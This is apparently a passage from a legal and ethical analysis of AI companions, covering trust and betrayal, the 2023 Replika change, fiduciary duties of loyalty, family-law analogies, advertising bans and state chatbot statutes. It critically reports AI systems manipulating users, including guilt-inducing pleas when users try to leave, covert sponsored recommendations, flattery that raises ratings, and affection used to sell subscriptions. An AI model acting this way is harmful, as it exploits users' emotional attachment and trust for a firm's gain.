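In *The Fake Friend Dilemma*, Erickson (2026) names the situation in which users trust an AI agent that appears supportive while pursuing goals that conflict with theirs. He lists covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance among the resulting harms, and considers structural and technical remedies. The sponsored book case is covert advertising, and the plea in the goodbye case is a kind of nudge.

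The idea helps explain why people may resent a hidden payment behind an assistant's recommendation more than one behind a billboard. But an assistant with conflicting goals betrays the user only if its friendly manner amounts to a commitment to them. Many car salesmen are friendly and have conflicting goals without betraying their customers. The dilemma also doesn't fit well with the case of a companion whose character was changed, because a firm might make such a change openly and for a good reason, such as protecting children.

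### Objections

#### Users know that it is software

Luria (2025) writes in *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* that most people already know they are not talking to a human, but chatbots still encourage a sense of connection. Hiniker and colleagues note that people often respond socially to computers while denying that they do. Lange therefore argues that users' expectations come from the product's design, which firms intend to outweigh what users already know.

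This is not fully convincing, because a design can make people feel cared for without giving them good reason to expect care. A horror film also makes people react as if the monster were real, but the studio does not owe them protection from it.

A better reply is that the man can know the character is software and still trust the company that runs it. The company encouraged him to believe that it would keep his secrets and not erase the character without warning.

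#### Customers expect commercial motives

People can trust a firm that sells AI companions even when they know it wants their money. Baier observes that shoppers can rely on a shopkeeper's interest in profit and also trust him not to want to harm them. Patients likewise trust doctors they pay. On Hawley's account, the firm's motives don't matter, because it can be committed to its users and keep that commitment purely for profit.

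Payment affects how much loyalty customers can expect. In an example from *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, a man who always has his hair cut by Nick goes to a rival because he is in a hurry. He may feel guilty, but he hasn't betrayed Nick, because their friendly relationship never included a commitment to loyalty. By the same reasoning, Nick would not betray his regular customers by closing his shop. An AI companion firm could say that it too has only had a year of friendly business with a customer. But Nick presumably never told his customers that he would always be there for them, as an AI companion might.

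*AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of complaints about Replika, found that some users saw the chatbot's apparent affection as a hypocritical way to sell the premium plan. One complained that the app tried to sell them a $110 subscription before even greeting them. This complaint is more about manipulation than betrayal, since the user had not yet had time to trust the product.

#### Misplaced trust is not betrayed trust

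A woman who mistakes an acquaintance for a close friend may feel betrayed when he doesn't visit her in hospital, but he has not betrayed her if he never gave her reason to think they were close. Baier suggests that for trust to be proper, the trusted person must have had some chance to accept it, reject it or warn the other person. A firm that sells AI companions has this chance in every conversation with a user, and some firms use the conversation to ask for more trust.

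The objection is stronger for general-purpose assistants. Santa Clara University's *The flip side of interacting for too long with a chatbot* reports that when OpenAI replaced an older ChatGPT model with GPT-5, some users grieved for what they called their "only friend", and the company temporarily brought the old model back. Lange thinks firms that foresee such attachments and do nothing to discourage them also have obligations, but weaker ones. This seems a fair compromise, because a user of an assistant may grieve as deeply as a user of a companion app, but the firm has done less to commit itself.

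### The power to change a companion

Lange bases his own argument on what he calls unilateral relationship revision power, not on betrayal. A firm has this power if it can act from outside the conversation, where the user cannot hold it to account, to change how a system interacts with that user.

In Lange's view, the norms of friendship and other personal relationships presuppose that each person's contributions are their own. They also presuppose that no outsider can dictate how either person behaves, or replace one of them while the relationship supposedly continues. He tests this with the example of a nanny. Parents choose her duties and can dismiss her, but if they dislike her temperament, they have to hire someone else. A company that sells AI companions can change a character's temperament overnight while keeping its name and chat history.

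This power is not wrong in itself, since novelists have it over their characters. The wrong, Lange argues, is to combine it with a product designed to make users expect the commitment and care of a personal relationship. He calls this "pro tanto" wrong, meaning that there is a weighty reason against it which other reasons can outweigh. He identifies three consequences:

- **Normative hollowing:** the character expresses concern, but nobody in the conversation has undertaken to care about the user.
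- **Displaced vulnerability:** the user confides in the character, but cannot confront the firm within the conversation about how it treats what he said.
- **Structural irreconcilability:** after a change, nobody in the conversation can answer for it or make amends.

Unlike betrayal, this wrong can occur even if nothing goes badly. If a man's companion stayed the same for ten years, the firm would not have betrayed him, but Lange would say that it had wronged him from the start. This is hard to accept if the firm was honest about its power and the man was happy with the arrangement. Firms also need the power to revise characters, for example to stop one from encouraging self-harm. Lange can reply that such benefits may outweigh the wrong, but then the main question is how a firm uses its power.

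His argument is most useful for explaining why users are so exposed. He also identifies a real alternative, a companion that runs on the user's own computer and under the user's control, which would not give any firm this power.

### The Replika change of 2023

Replika's removal of erotic roleplay, part of a paid subscription, is the best-known real example of a company changing an AI companion. The Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?* reports that Luka, the company behind the app, removed the feature after facing a ban from Italy's data protection authority. According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), the removal applied worldwide, Luka also strengthened age checks, and characters that used to join in now replied, "let's change the subject".

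*Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that about half of Replika's users had designated their companion as a romantic partner. It cites a Harvard Business School working paper which found that the share of posts about mental health on Replika's Reddit forum rose fivefold after the update, from 0.13 to 0.65 percent. That is still only about one post in 150, and people who post there may be more attached to the app than most users. A moderator acknowledged users' "anger, grief, anxiety, despair, depression, sadness" and directed them to support, including a suicide prevention forum. Lange cites a study of Reddit discussions in which users treated the lost features as part of who their companions were and called the removal a "betrayal".

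The change could be called a betrayal because Luka had marketed Replika as a caring friend, sold intimacy as a feature and then withdrew it from people who had come to depend on it. The regulator's action weakens that argument. Luka was responding to outside pressure, partly over children's access to sexual content, and had not obviously sacrificed its users to benefit itself or a competitor. On the loyalty account, it probably let them down without betraying them. It could still have wronged them by how it made the change, since even a firm that has to withdraw a feature quickly can tell users why and help them prepare.

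On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before 1 February return to their original companions. This suggests the company thought it owed these users something it did not owe newer ones, though it may simply have wanted to avoid losing paying subscribers. Lange argues that even reversing an update does not repair the relationship, because the reversal is another product decision by the same firm and not an acknowledgement to the user. This seems too strict, since many users presumably wanted their companion back more than an apology, and a company can apologise outside the app. But Lange is right that restoring the old version could not assure users that Luka would not change their companions again.

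### Evidence that users trust the firm

Grief alone does not show that users trusted anyone. People also grieve when a favourite café closes, without thinking the owner has betrayed them. After an update, some Replika users said their companion had become "a different person", which describes a loss. Calling the update a "betrayal" goes further, because it accuses someone of wrongly causing that loss. To distinguish a sense of betrayal from grief, researchers could look at whom users blame, and whether they ask for a refund or for an explanation and an apology.

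How users behaved before the change also helps show whether they trusted the firm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, beyond a certain point, the more people monitor someone, the less they trust him. A user who saves his conversations every week and studies each update is relying on the firm warily. *Alignment Is Not Enough* reports that some people told Replika secrets they had never told a human. This is better evidence of trust, but it isn't conclusive, since people also confide in diaries.

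To separate trust from reliance more directly, researchers could make the same change to several groups' AI companions and give each group a different explanation, such as a technical fault, a child safety rule or a plan to save money. People who merely relied on the product should be about equally disappointed whatever the reason, while people who trusted the firm should be angrier if the character changed to save money than if it changed because of a technical fault. Asking people beforehand whether they trusted the firm would be less informative because, as Baier observes, people tend to notice trust only when it is damaged.

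These methods could show that users trust the firm, but showing that the firm gave them reason to requires evidence of what it did. If its staff tracked how strongly users believed that a character would always be there for them, and treated a higher score as a success, the firm could hardly dismiss their trust as a misunderstanding.

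## Legal duties of loyalty and other rules for relationships

The law treats some betrayals of trust as wrongs even if the victim loses nothing. A lawyer who secretly takes money from the other side wrongs her client even if the client wins. Several scholars want companies to owe similar duties to people who come to depend on their AI systems. Other proposals draw on family law or would keep advertising out of companion conversations. Some American states have already passed laws that forbid pleas like the one in the goodbye case when the user is a child.

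### What a fiduciary owes

Lawyers, trustees and company directors become fiduciaries by taking on the role. In other relationships, Lange explains, courts look at the facts to decide whether one party undertook, expressly or by implication, to act in the other's interest, and whether the other reasonably relied on this. Power alone does not make someone a fiduciary. For example, an employer has great power over an employee's life but is not normally her fiduciary.

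A car dealer can recommend whichever car earns him the most, as long as he doesn't mislead anyone. A fiduciary cannot favour himself or a third party at the beneficiary's expense, and he generally needs the beneficiary's informed consent before he acts under a conflict of interest.

A fiduciary who breaks this rule may have to give up his profit even if the beneficiary lost nothing. In the English case *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), a family trust owned a minority of the shares in a textile company. The trust's solicitor and one of its beneficiaries used information they had gained while representing the trust to buy most of the other shares with their own money. They improved the company, and the trust made a profit too. The House of Lords accepted that they had acted honestly but still ordered them to hand over their profit, less a generous payment for their work.

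This seemingly harsh rule protects beneficiaries, who can rarely find out why a fiduciary made a decision or what a loyal fiduciary would have done. If they had to prove a loss, many disloyal decisions would go unpunished. Taking away the profit also removes much of the temptation to be disloyal.

This remedy would suit the goodbye case, because nobody would have to put a price on the woman's twenty minutes. A court would still have to work out how much of the firm's revenue came from the pleas.

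### Information fiduciaries

In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin proposed that some online companies should owe fiduciary duties to their users. Users of companies such as Google and Facebook are in a similar position to patients and legal clients because they give the company sensitive information, depend on its services and cannot see what it does with the data. These duties would be lighter than a doctor's. A social network would not have to look after its users' health and could still sell advertising, but it could not use their information to betray them.

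Balkin's proposal also responded to free speech objections. Publishing is normally protected speech, but a lawyer's relationship with a client allows a state to punish the lawyer for publishing the client's secrets. Balkin argued that the same reasoning could support rules for online companies.

Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They pointed out that company directors already owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its shareholders, so a director cannot also be loyal to users when users' interests conflict with profits. They argued that a company that depends on targeted advertising always has this conflict, because it earns more by collecting more data and holding people's attention for longer. A strict duty of loyalty would end that business, while a duty weak enough to let it continue might achieve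 very little. They also feared that the reassuring label "information fiduciary" would distract legislators from stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant companies.

The objection about shareholders is the weaker of the two. Directors must pursue profit within the law, so a car maker's board cannot ignore safety rules even if they reduce dividends. If a statute required loyalty to users, directors would have to comply. Their position would be less clear if a court inferred the duty from older cases.

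The objection about advertising is more serious, and it applies to any AI companion firm that earns more from longer sessions. It applies less to a firm that charges a flat monthly fee, since long conversations cost that firm money. But the firm still wants subscribers to renew, and a user who feels guilty about leaving a character may be more likely to renew.

### Lange's case for duties to AI users

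Lange proposes a narrower duty, which would cover AI assistants and companions that people use over weeks or months, not online platforms in general. The argument starts from three features of these relationships:

- **Discretionary control:** the firm's decisions about the system affect users' mental health, judgement, time and attention.
- **Vulnerability:** users cannot check those decisions or protect themselves against them.
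- **Reliance:** users depend on the firm more as they share information, customise the system and become attached to it.

These features make the firm a fiduciary only once it has also undertaken to act for its users. Lange thinks a firm does this by designing a product that seems attentive to them and concerned for them. The undertaking is stronger if the product is meant for companionship or sensitive advice, invites people to disclose a lot, or is designed for long-term use. Once a product passes the threshold, the firm owes all four duties below, although the maker of a companion must do more to meet them than the maker of a productivity tool. Lange believes that a general-purpose assistant also passes the threshold if someone has used it for months and given it personal context.

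| Duty | What it requires of the firm | Possible breach |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Not to put its own interests, or a third party's, above the user's | It trains a companion for longer sessions at users' expense |
| Care | To find out how its product affects users, and act on what it learns | It never checks whether months of use are making some users delusional |
| Candour | To tell users what they need to know, both at the start and when something changes | Its character promises to stay forever, but the firm may withdraw it next month |
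| Good faith | To use its control only for purposes that fit the relationship users signed up for | It changes a character to suit its managers' view of how users should live |

Whether design can create such an undertaking is open to dispute. The legal scholars Easterbrook and Fischel see fiduciary duties as default contract terms that the parties would have chosen if they had bargained. On that view, a firm might be able to exclude the duties in its terms of service. Lange notes that fiduciary law typically recognises an undertaking even if a contract disavows it, but does not settle the debate. A court may still hesitate to find an undertaking when every user has accepted terms that deny it.

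#### Care, candour and good faith

The duty of care includes a duty to investigate. A firm is in breach if it could detect a pattern of harm but doesn't look for it, even if it could not have prevented the harm. The duty also requires firms to watch their users more closely, which Lange admits is a form of power over them. A firm may encrypt conversations to protect privacy, but not to avoid learning what it ought to know. An investigator would have to establish the firm's reasons to distinguish the two, which again raises the problem of proving intent.

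Lange concludes that a system must be candid in the conversation itself, as well as in a warning when someone signs up. A user may read at sign-up that the system tends to flatter people and still believe its praise for her business plan, because she has forgotten the warning or thinks this time is different.

To show why good faith is a separate duty, Lange imagines a firm that makes its assistant push back on users' requests more often. The firm thinks the change will be good for users, expects it to reduce engagement, and announces it in advance with its reasons. The firm has no commercial conflict of interest, has ignored no evidence of harm and has hidden nothing. But it has imposed its own idea of what is good for users on people who chose an assistant that behaved differently, including some who had set it up that way. Lange compares the firm to a trustee who invests competently but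 lets her political ideology guide her choices.

This is persuasive when an update overrides a setting the user chose, but less so for changes to default behaviour, since firms can hardly improve a product without some view of what is good for its users. Lange does allow changes that the law requires or that prevent abuse or protect children, if that is the firm's real reason.

#### Eliminate, neutralise or cease

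Only some of the measures a firm might use to train its AI system create a conflict of loyalty. If the firm trains the system on evidence that users benefit, its interests align with theirs. User ratings are an imperfect guide to benefit, so relying on them at first raises a question about the duty of care. It becomes disloyal if the firm knows that ratings reward flattery and doesn't fix the problem because doing so would reduce engagement. Measures tied to retention or revenue create a direct conflict.

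Lange applies a rule from fiduciary law to such conflicts. The firm must eliminate a conflict if it can. Otherwise it must neutralise the conflict, so that it does not affect decisions about users, or stop the activity if it can do neither. To neutralise it, a firm could separate the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the system's behaviour, let independent reviewers examine the system's training, record the reasons for its decisions, and make particular people responsible for them.

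Lange thinks these measures may work less well for AI than for finance. A financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, so a supervisor can compare the advice with what an adviser without a commission would say. A commercial assistant may be trained to increase the engagement measure itself, and moving staff to another floor does not change what the model has already learned.

A firm that trains directly on session length could stop doing so, which makes the conflict look easier to eliminate than Lange suggests. The conflict is harder to remove when the firm trains on user approval, because people may approve of the replies that keep them talking. Managers who choose between two versions of a character will also still know which one keeps more subscribers.

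Lange's account of loyalty contains some tension. He argues that a conflict of interest is itself a breach, regardless of harm, just as a trustee does wrong by investing trust money in her own venture even if it succeeds. But he also writes that a firm can be loyal while having a commercial interest in engagement, as long as it does not put that interest above the user's. On the stricter version, a firm breaches its duty as soon as it trains a companion to prolong sessions, whereas on the milder version someone must also show that the firm favoured itself over its users.

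Lange's duties are also standards for how companies organise themselves, and they do not give individuals a basis for lawsuits. A court or legislature would have to decide whether users could sue and whether firms must give up their profits.

### Designing assistants as fiduciaries

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, makes a related proposal for designers. Balkin bases fiduciary duties mainly on the information companies hold, whereas Erickson bases them on designs that make a system seem like an understanding and competent adviser. Such a system should act in the user's best interest, deal openly with conflicts of interest and protect what the user tells it.

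In one of Erickson's examples, a user asks about small-business loans on a platform that has received money from payday lenders. The assistant would have to disclose the funding, perhaps at the top of its answer. If a conflict were serious enough, the assistant might explain the conflict and refuse to answer. Erickson's test for disclosure is whether a reasonable person would consider the assistant compromised by its owner's finances, structure or politics. Under that test, xAI's Grok might have to warn users who ask about Elon Musk.

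The law can require loyalty from a company whether or not its chatbot can be loyal. Erickson makes this point in reply to the objection that a chatbot is a tool, like a hammer, and nobody expects loyalty from a tool. Erickson also argues that a hammer, unlike a chatbot, does not present itself as an adviser on every part of its owner's life.

Erickson's answer to doubts about feasibility is weaker. He points out that doctors and lawyers already work under fiduciary duties. But a lawyer can use her judgement about each client, while an AI company has to set rules for millions of conversations that no employee will read. It is much easier to design a product to disclose a conflict of interest than to assess what would be best for each person.

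### Three of the example cases

In the goodbye case, the disloyal act would be the firm's decision to train its system for longer sessions at users' expense. The woman would not have to show that the plea deceived her, that she lost anything, or that anyone at the firm wanted her to feel guilty. The firm could answer that she enjoys long conversations, but this would be a good defence only if it had measured her enjoyment and not just the time she spent.

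The sponsored book case depends on how the reader has used the assistant. If she has relied on it for months, the publisher's payment resembles a secret commission. An agent who takes one must normally hand it over to his client, so by analogy the reader could claim whatever the publisher paid for steering her, even if she loved the novel. If she was using the assistant for the first time, her case would probably not meet Lange's threshold, and the same hidden payment would not count as a betrayal. Consumer law can treat both cases alike, which seems preferable because the practice misleads both readers equally.

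The changed companion case mainly involves candour and good faith. Lange would require the firm to give the man advance notice and reasons, a reasonable transition period, and access to his conversation history, in a portable form if the firm's systems permit. An overnight change would breach candour even if the firm had a good reason for it. Whether the firm acted in good faith would depend on that reason. A firm that had to comply with a new child safety law would be in a much better position than one that claimed to be protecting children but really wanted to save money.

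These duties would give the man grounds for complaint that tort law does not. He still might not get the old character back, because the duties regulate how a firm changes its product and do not require it to run the same version forever.

### Objections to a duty of loyalty

#### Vagueness

A 2025 North Carolina bill, SB 624, would have given chatbot platforms a duty of loyalty to their users. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025) objects that the duty is vague and undefined in existing case law. Companies worried about liability might overcorrect and make AI companions harder to use, for minors and possibly for everyone.

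Fiduciary duties are open-ended on purpose, because nobody can list in advance every way of abusing someone's trust. Trustees can consult centuries of court decisions about what loyalty means, but there are none about how a companion character may speak to its users. A legislature could reduce this uncertainty by combining a general duty with a list of forbidden practices.

#### Paternalism

A firm that must serve users' interests has to decide what those interests are. Suppose a man talks to his AI companion for six hours a day and says he is happy. The duty of care requires the firm to find out whether he is being harmed, and good faith requires it not to cut him off merely because its managers disapprove. Lange suggests that independent reviewers could check how firms distinguish impaired judgement from a genuine preference. This would help keep commercial motives out of the decision,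 but someone other than the man would still make it.

Erickson uses the milder example of a user who asks for the best vape. A fiduciary assistant could answer and mention the risks, as a sensible adviser would, and refuse only seriously unethical or illegal requests. Erickson would also consider how severe and likely the harm is, and whether it affects others.

#### Users with conflicting interests

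A lawyer can usually decline a client whose interests conflict with another client's, but a company that offers AI companions may serve millions of people with one model. An update that stops the model from encouraging delusions could make it seem cold to users who were never at risk. Lange leaves such conflicts for later work.

Pension trustees face a version of this problem when they owe duties to both young and retired members. The law requires them to treat the groups fairly, not to give each member the best possible result. An AI firm can offer different settings to different users, an option trustees often lack. But this would not help if a person most at risk chose the most dangerous setting.

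#### Locally run models

The main reasons for a continuing duty disappear when people run a model on their own computers, beyond the firm's control. However, the model may already have learned during training to plead with people. Lange does not decide whether fiduciary duties should then fall on the original developer, the person who runs the model or nobody. Product liability may be a better fit, since a developer can be liable for a defect that existed when it released the model.

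### Family law and lies between intimates

Huntington (2025) argues in *AI Companions and the Lessons of Family Law* that AI companionship is a new kind of relationship and that legislators should learn from the law that already regulates close relationships. An earlier draft, *AI Companions and Family Law*, answers the objection that relationships are private. Family law supports stable relationships because children and adults need them, and it intervenes in abusive ones because attachment leaves people open to exploitation. Both reasons can apply to someone attached to a chatbot, even though the chatbot feels nothing in return.

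Huntington draws general lessons from family law, but does not want the law to treat chatbots as spouses. Family law often intervenes to correct an imbalance of power, and here the imbalance is between the user and a technology company. The law requires human therapists to have training and a licence, so she thinks a companion sold as a therapist should face some similar check. She expects laws on chatbots to have more success in the states than in Congress, and to win wider support if they protect children.

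Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment* turns Huntington's approach into questions regulators might ask, such as whether the design lets users detach, whether the firm makes clear that the empathy is synthetic, and whether there are safeguards against over-reliance and coercive intimacy. The question about detachment fits the goodbye case closely because it concerns whether a person can leave easily. A regulator would not need to find a false statement or a financial loss.

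Family law is a less encouraging model for people who want compensation. In *Intimate Lies and the Law* (2019), the legal scholar Jill Hasday shows that American courts rarely compensate people deceived by a lover or spouse, even when the same lie between strangers might count as fraud. Judges have reasoned that courts should stay out of private life, that such lies are common, and that people should be more careful about whom they trust. Beginning in the 1930s, many states also abolished lawsuits over broken engagements and similar wrongs, partly for fear of blackmail. Hasday thinks the courts have gone too far and proposes that they begin by presuming that a deceived intimate can use the same legal remedies as anyone else.

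This creates a risk for users of AI companions. If the man whose companion changed describes his loss as the end of a relationship, the firm's lawyers may reply that courts do not award compensation for heartbreak, so he might have a better chance of winning his case if he describes himself as a customer.

But most of the reasons for keeping courts out of love affairs don't apply to a company. It has no intimate life for a trial to expose. It often has complete records of what its system said, whereas lovers usually have to rely on memory. It also repeats the same conduct with thousands of people, so a judgment could change a business practice as well as punish conduct in one relationship. Grief is still hard to value in money, though, and there is still good reason not to enforce every declaration of love, since that would make even a fictional romance risky for the company.

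Courts could take users' attachment to AI characters seriously without treating firms as leniently as they treat lovers. A user could base a claim on what the firm did with their secrets, money or reliance, without asking the court to decide whether the character's affection was sincere.

### Keeping advertising out of companion conversations

Figueroa proposes a more specific rule. People talk to an AI companion for comfort and understanding, and they interpret what it says accordingly. If the companion responds to a user's insecurity by sympathetically recommending a beauty product, its sympathy becomes part of an advertisement. Figueroa objects even if everything the companion says about the product is true, because the companion has turned a conversation about the user's feelings into a sales pitch without telling her.

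The law already draws similar boundaries elsewhere. The federal Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act targets companies that make shoppers an offer just after they buy from another seller, so that it looks like part of the same purchase. In 1997 the FTC challenged the Joe Camel campaign, which used a cartoon character to advertise cigarettes. Figueroa argues that the campaign disguised selling as children's entertainment.

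A companion app can also use affection to sell subscriptions. Figueroa describes how the researcher Claire Boine downloaded Replika and set it to friendship mode. Within three minutes, after sixteen messages, it told her it missed her and offered to send a selfie. The app then showed a blurred, sexually suggestive picture that she could see clearly only if she subscribed.

Figueroa recommends amending companion chatbot laws to ban advertising that is embedded in the dialogue or attributed to the character. This is broader than the ban proposed in the article's abstract, which covers only undisclosed promotion, because it would seem to cover labelled advertisements too. The broader ban is probably more useful, since labels made no significant difference in the book experiment and someone confiding in a companion may be even less likely to treat its advice as an advertisement.

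The rule would not require proof of intent, loss or a fiduciary relationship. Its weakness is that it is hard to define which conversations it should cover. The sponsored book case involves a general-purpose assistant, and Figueroa notes that advertising has appeared first in these assistants, while companion apps have not yet fully adopted it. A reader who asks for a novel is also asking for a product recommendation and can expect some commerce, so a rule against hidden payments makes more sense for her than a complete ban. If she had just been telling the same assistant about her divorce, it would be harder to say which rule should apply.

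### Companion chatbot statutes

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with companion chatbot laws by mid-2026 but names only eleven. The laws generally require firms to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to direct suicidal users to help. They differ more on manipulation, as the laws of three western states show.

| | California SB 243 | Washington HB 2225 | Oregon SB 1546 |
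|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Notice that the chatbot is an AI | If a reasonable person would otherwise be misled | Always, at the start and every three hours | If a reasonable person would otherwise think it human |
| Pleas when a minor wants to leave | No rule | Firm must take reasonable measures to prohibit them | Firm must take reasonable measures to prevent them |
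| When the rules for minors apply | Firm knows the user is a minor | Firm knows, or the chatbot is directed to minors | Firm knows or has reason to believe it |
| Private lawsuits | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Through the state's Consumer Protection Act | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is mainly about disclosure and self-harm. When a firm knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. The bill does not address guilt trips. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that in September Governor Gavin Newsom signed further bills to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions.

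The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires firms to take reasonable measures to prohibit eight "manipulative engagement techniques" when the user is a minor. One of them, which matches the goodbye case almost exactly, is "simulating feelings of emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" after a user indicates "a desire to end a conversation". Others include encouraging minors to keep things from their parents, promoting isolation from family or friends, and presenting purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship.

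The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) has a similar rule against "unsolicited messages of simulated emotional distress, loneliness or abandonment" when a minor wants to leave. It also covers other attempts "to arouse guilt or sympathy in the user". Neither state requires proof that anyone at the firm wanted the system to express loneliness.

Oregon also restricts giving minors rewards or affirmations "with the purpose of reinforcing behavior or maximizing the time" they spend with the companion. These are rewards for the user, such as praise for returning every day, not the rewards developers use in training. The word "purpose" could revive the argument about intent, because a firm might say that its system praises users only because it learned to. Washington's ban on excessive praise "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" raises the same problem, and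 it is also unclear how much praise is excessive.

These laws partly address the complaint that a duty of loyalty is too vague. An engineer can test whether a character claims to be lonely when a child says goodnight, even if she does not know what loyalty requires. The laws' scope is less clear. IAPP's *A View from DC* warns that Washington's broad definition could cover ordinary companies that use conversational bots to build brand loyalty. The statute exempts customer service bots, but not those that sustain a relationship and are likely to elicit emotional responses from users.

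Enforcement also differs. A breach of Washington's law automatically counts as an unfair or deceptive act under its Consumer Protection Act, so the attorney general would not have to argue that the injury was substantial, as the FTC would. Private claims under that act require an injury to business or property, so a teenager who lost only twenty minutes would probably have no claim of her own. In Oregon she could recover $1,000 if she showed an "injury in fact", which does not have to be a loss of money.

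The woman in the goodbye case is an adult, so none of these three laws forbids the plea she received. MultiState reports that some other states apply their restrictions to all users to avoid checking ages. A firm can respond to rules for minors by excluding them, as Character.AI announced in October 2025, and leave its product for adults unchanged. There is a reasonable case for giving adults more freedom, since some may want a character that acts hurt when they leave, but firms could keep this behaviour off by default.

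These statutes offer even less to the man whose companion changed. All three require firms to tell at least some users that a character is artificial, but none requires firms to give notice before altering or withdrawing it.
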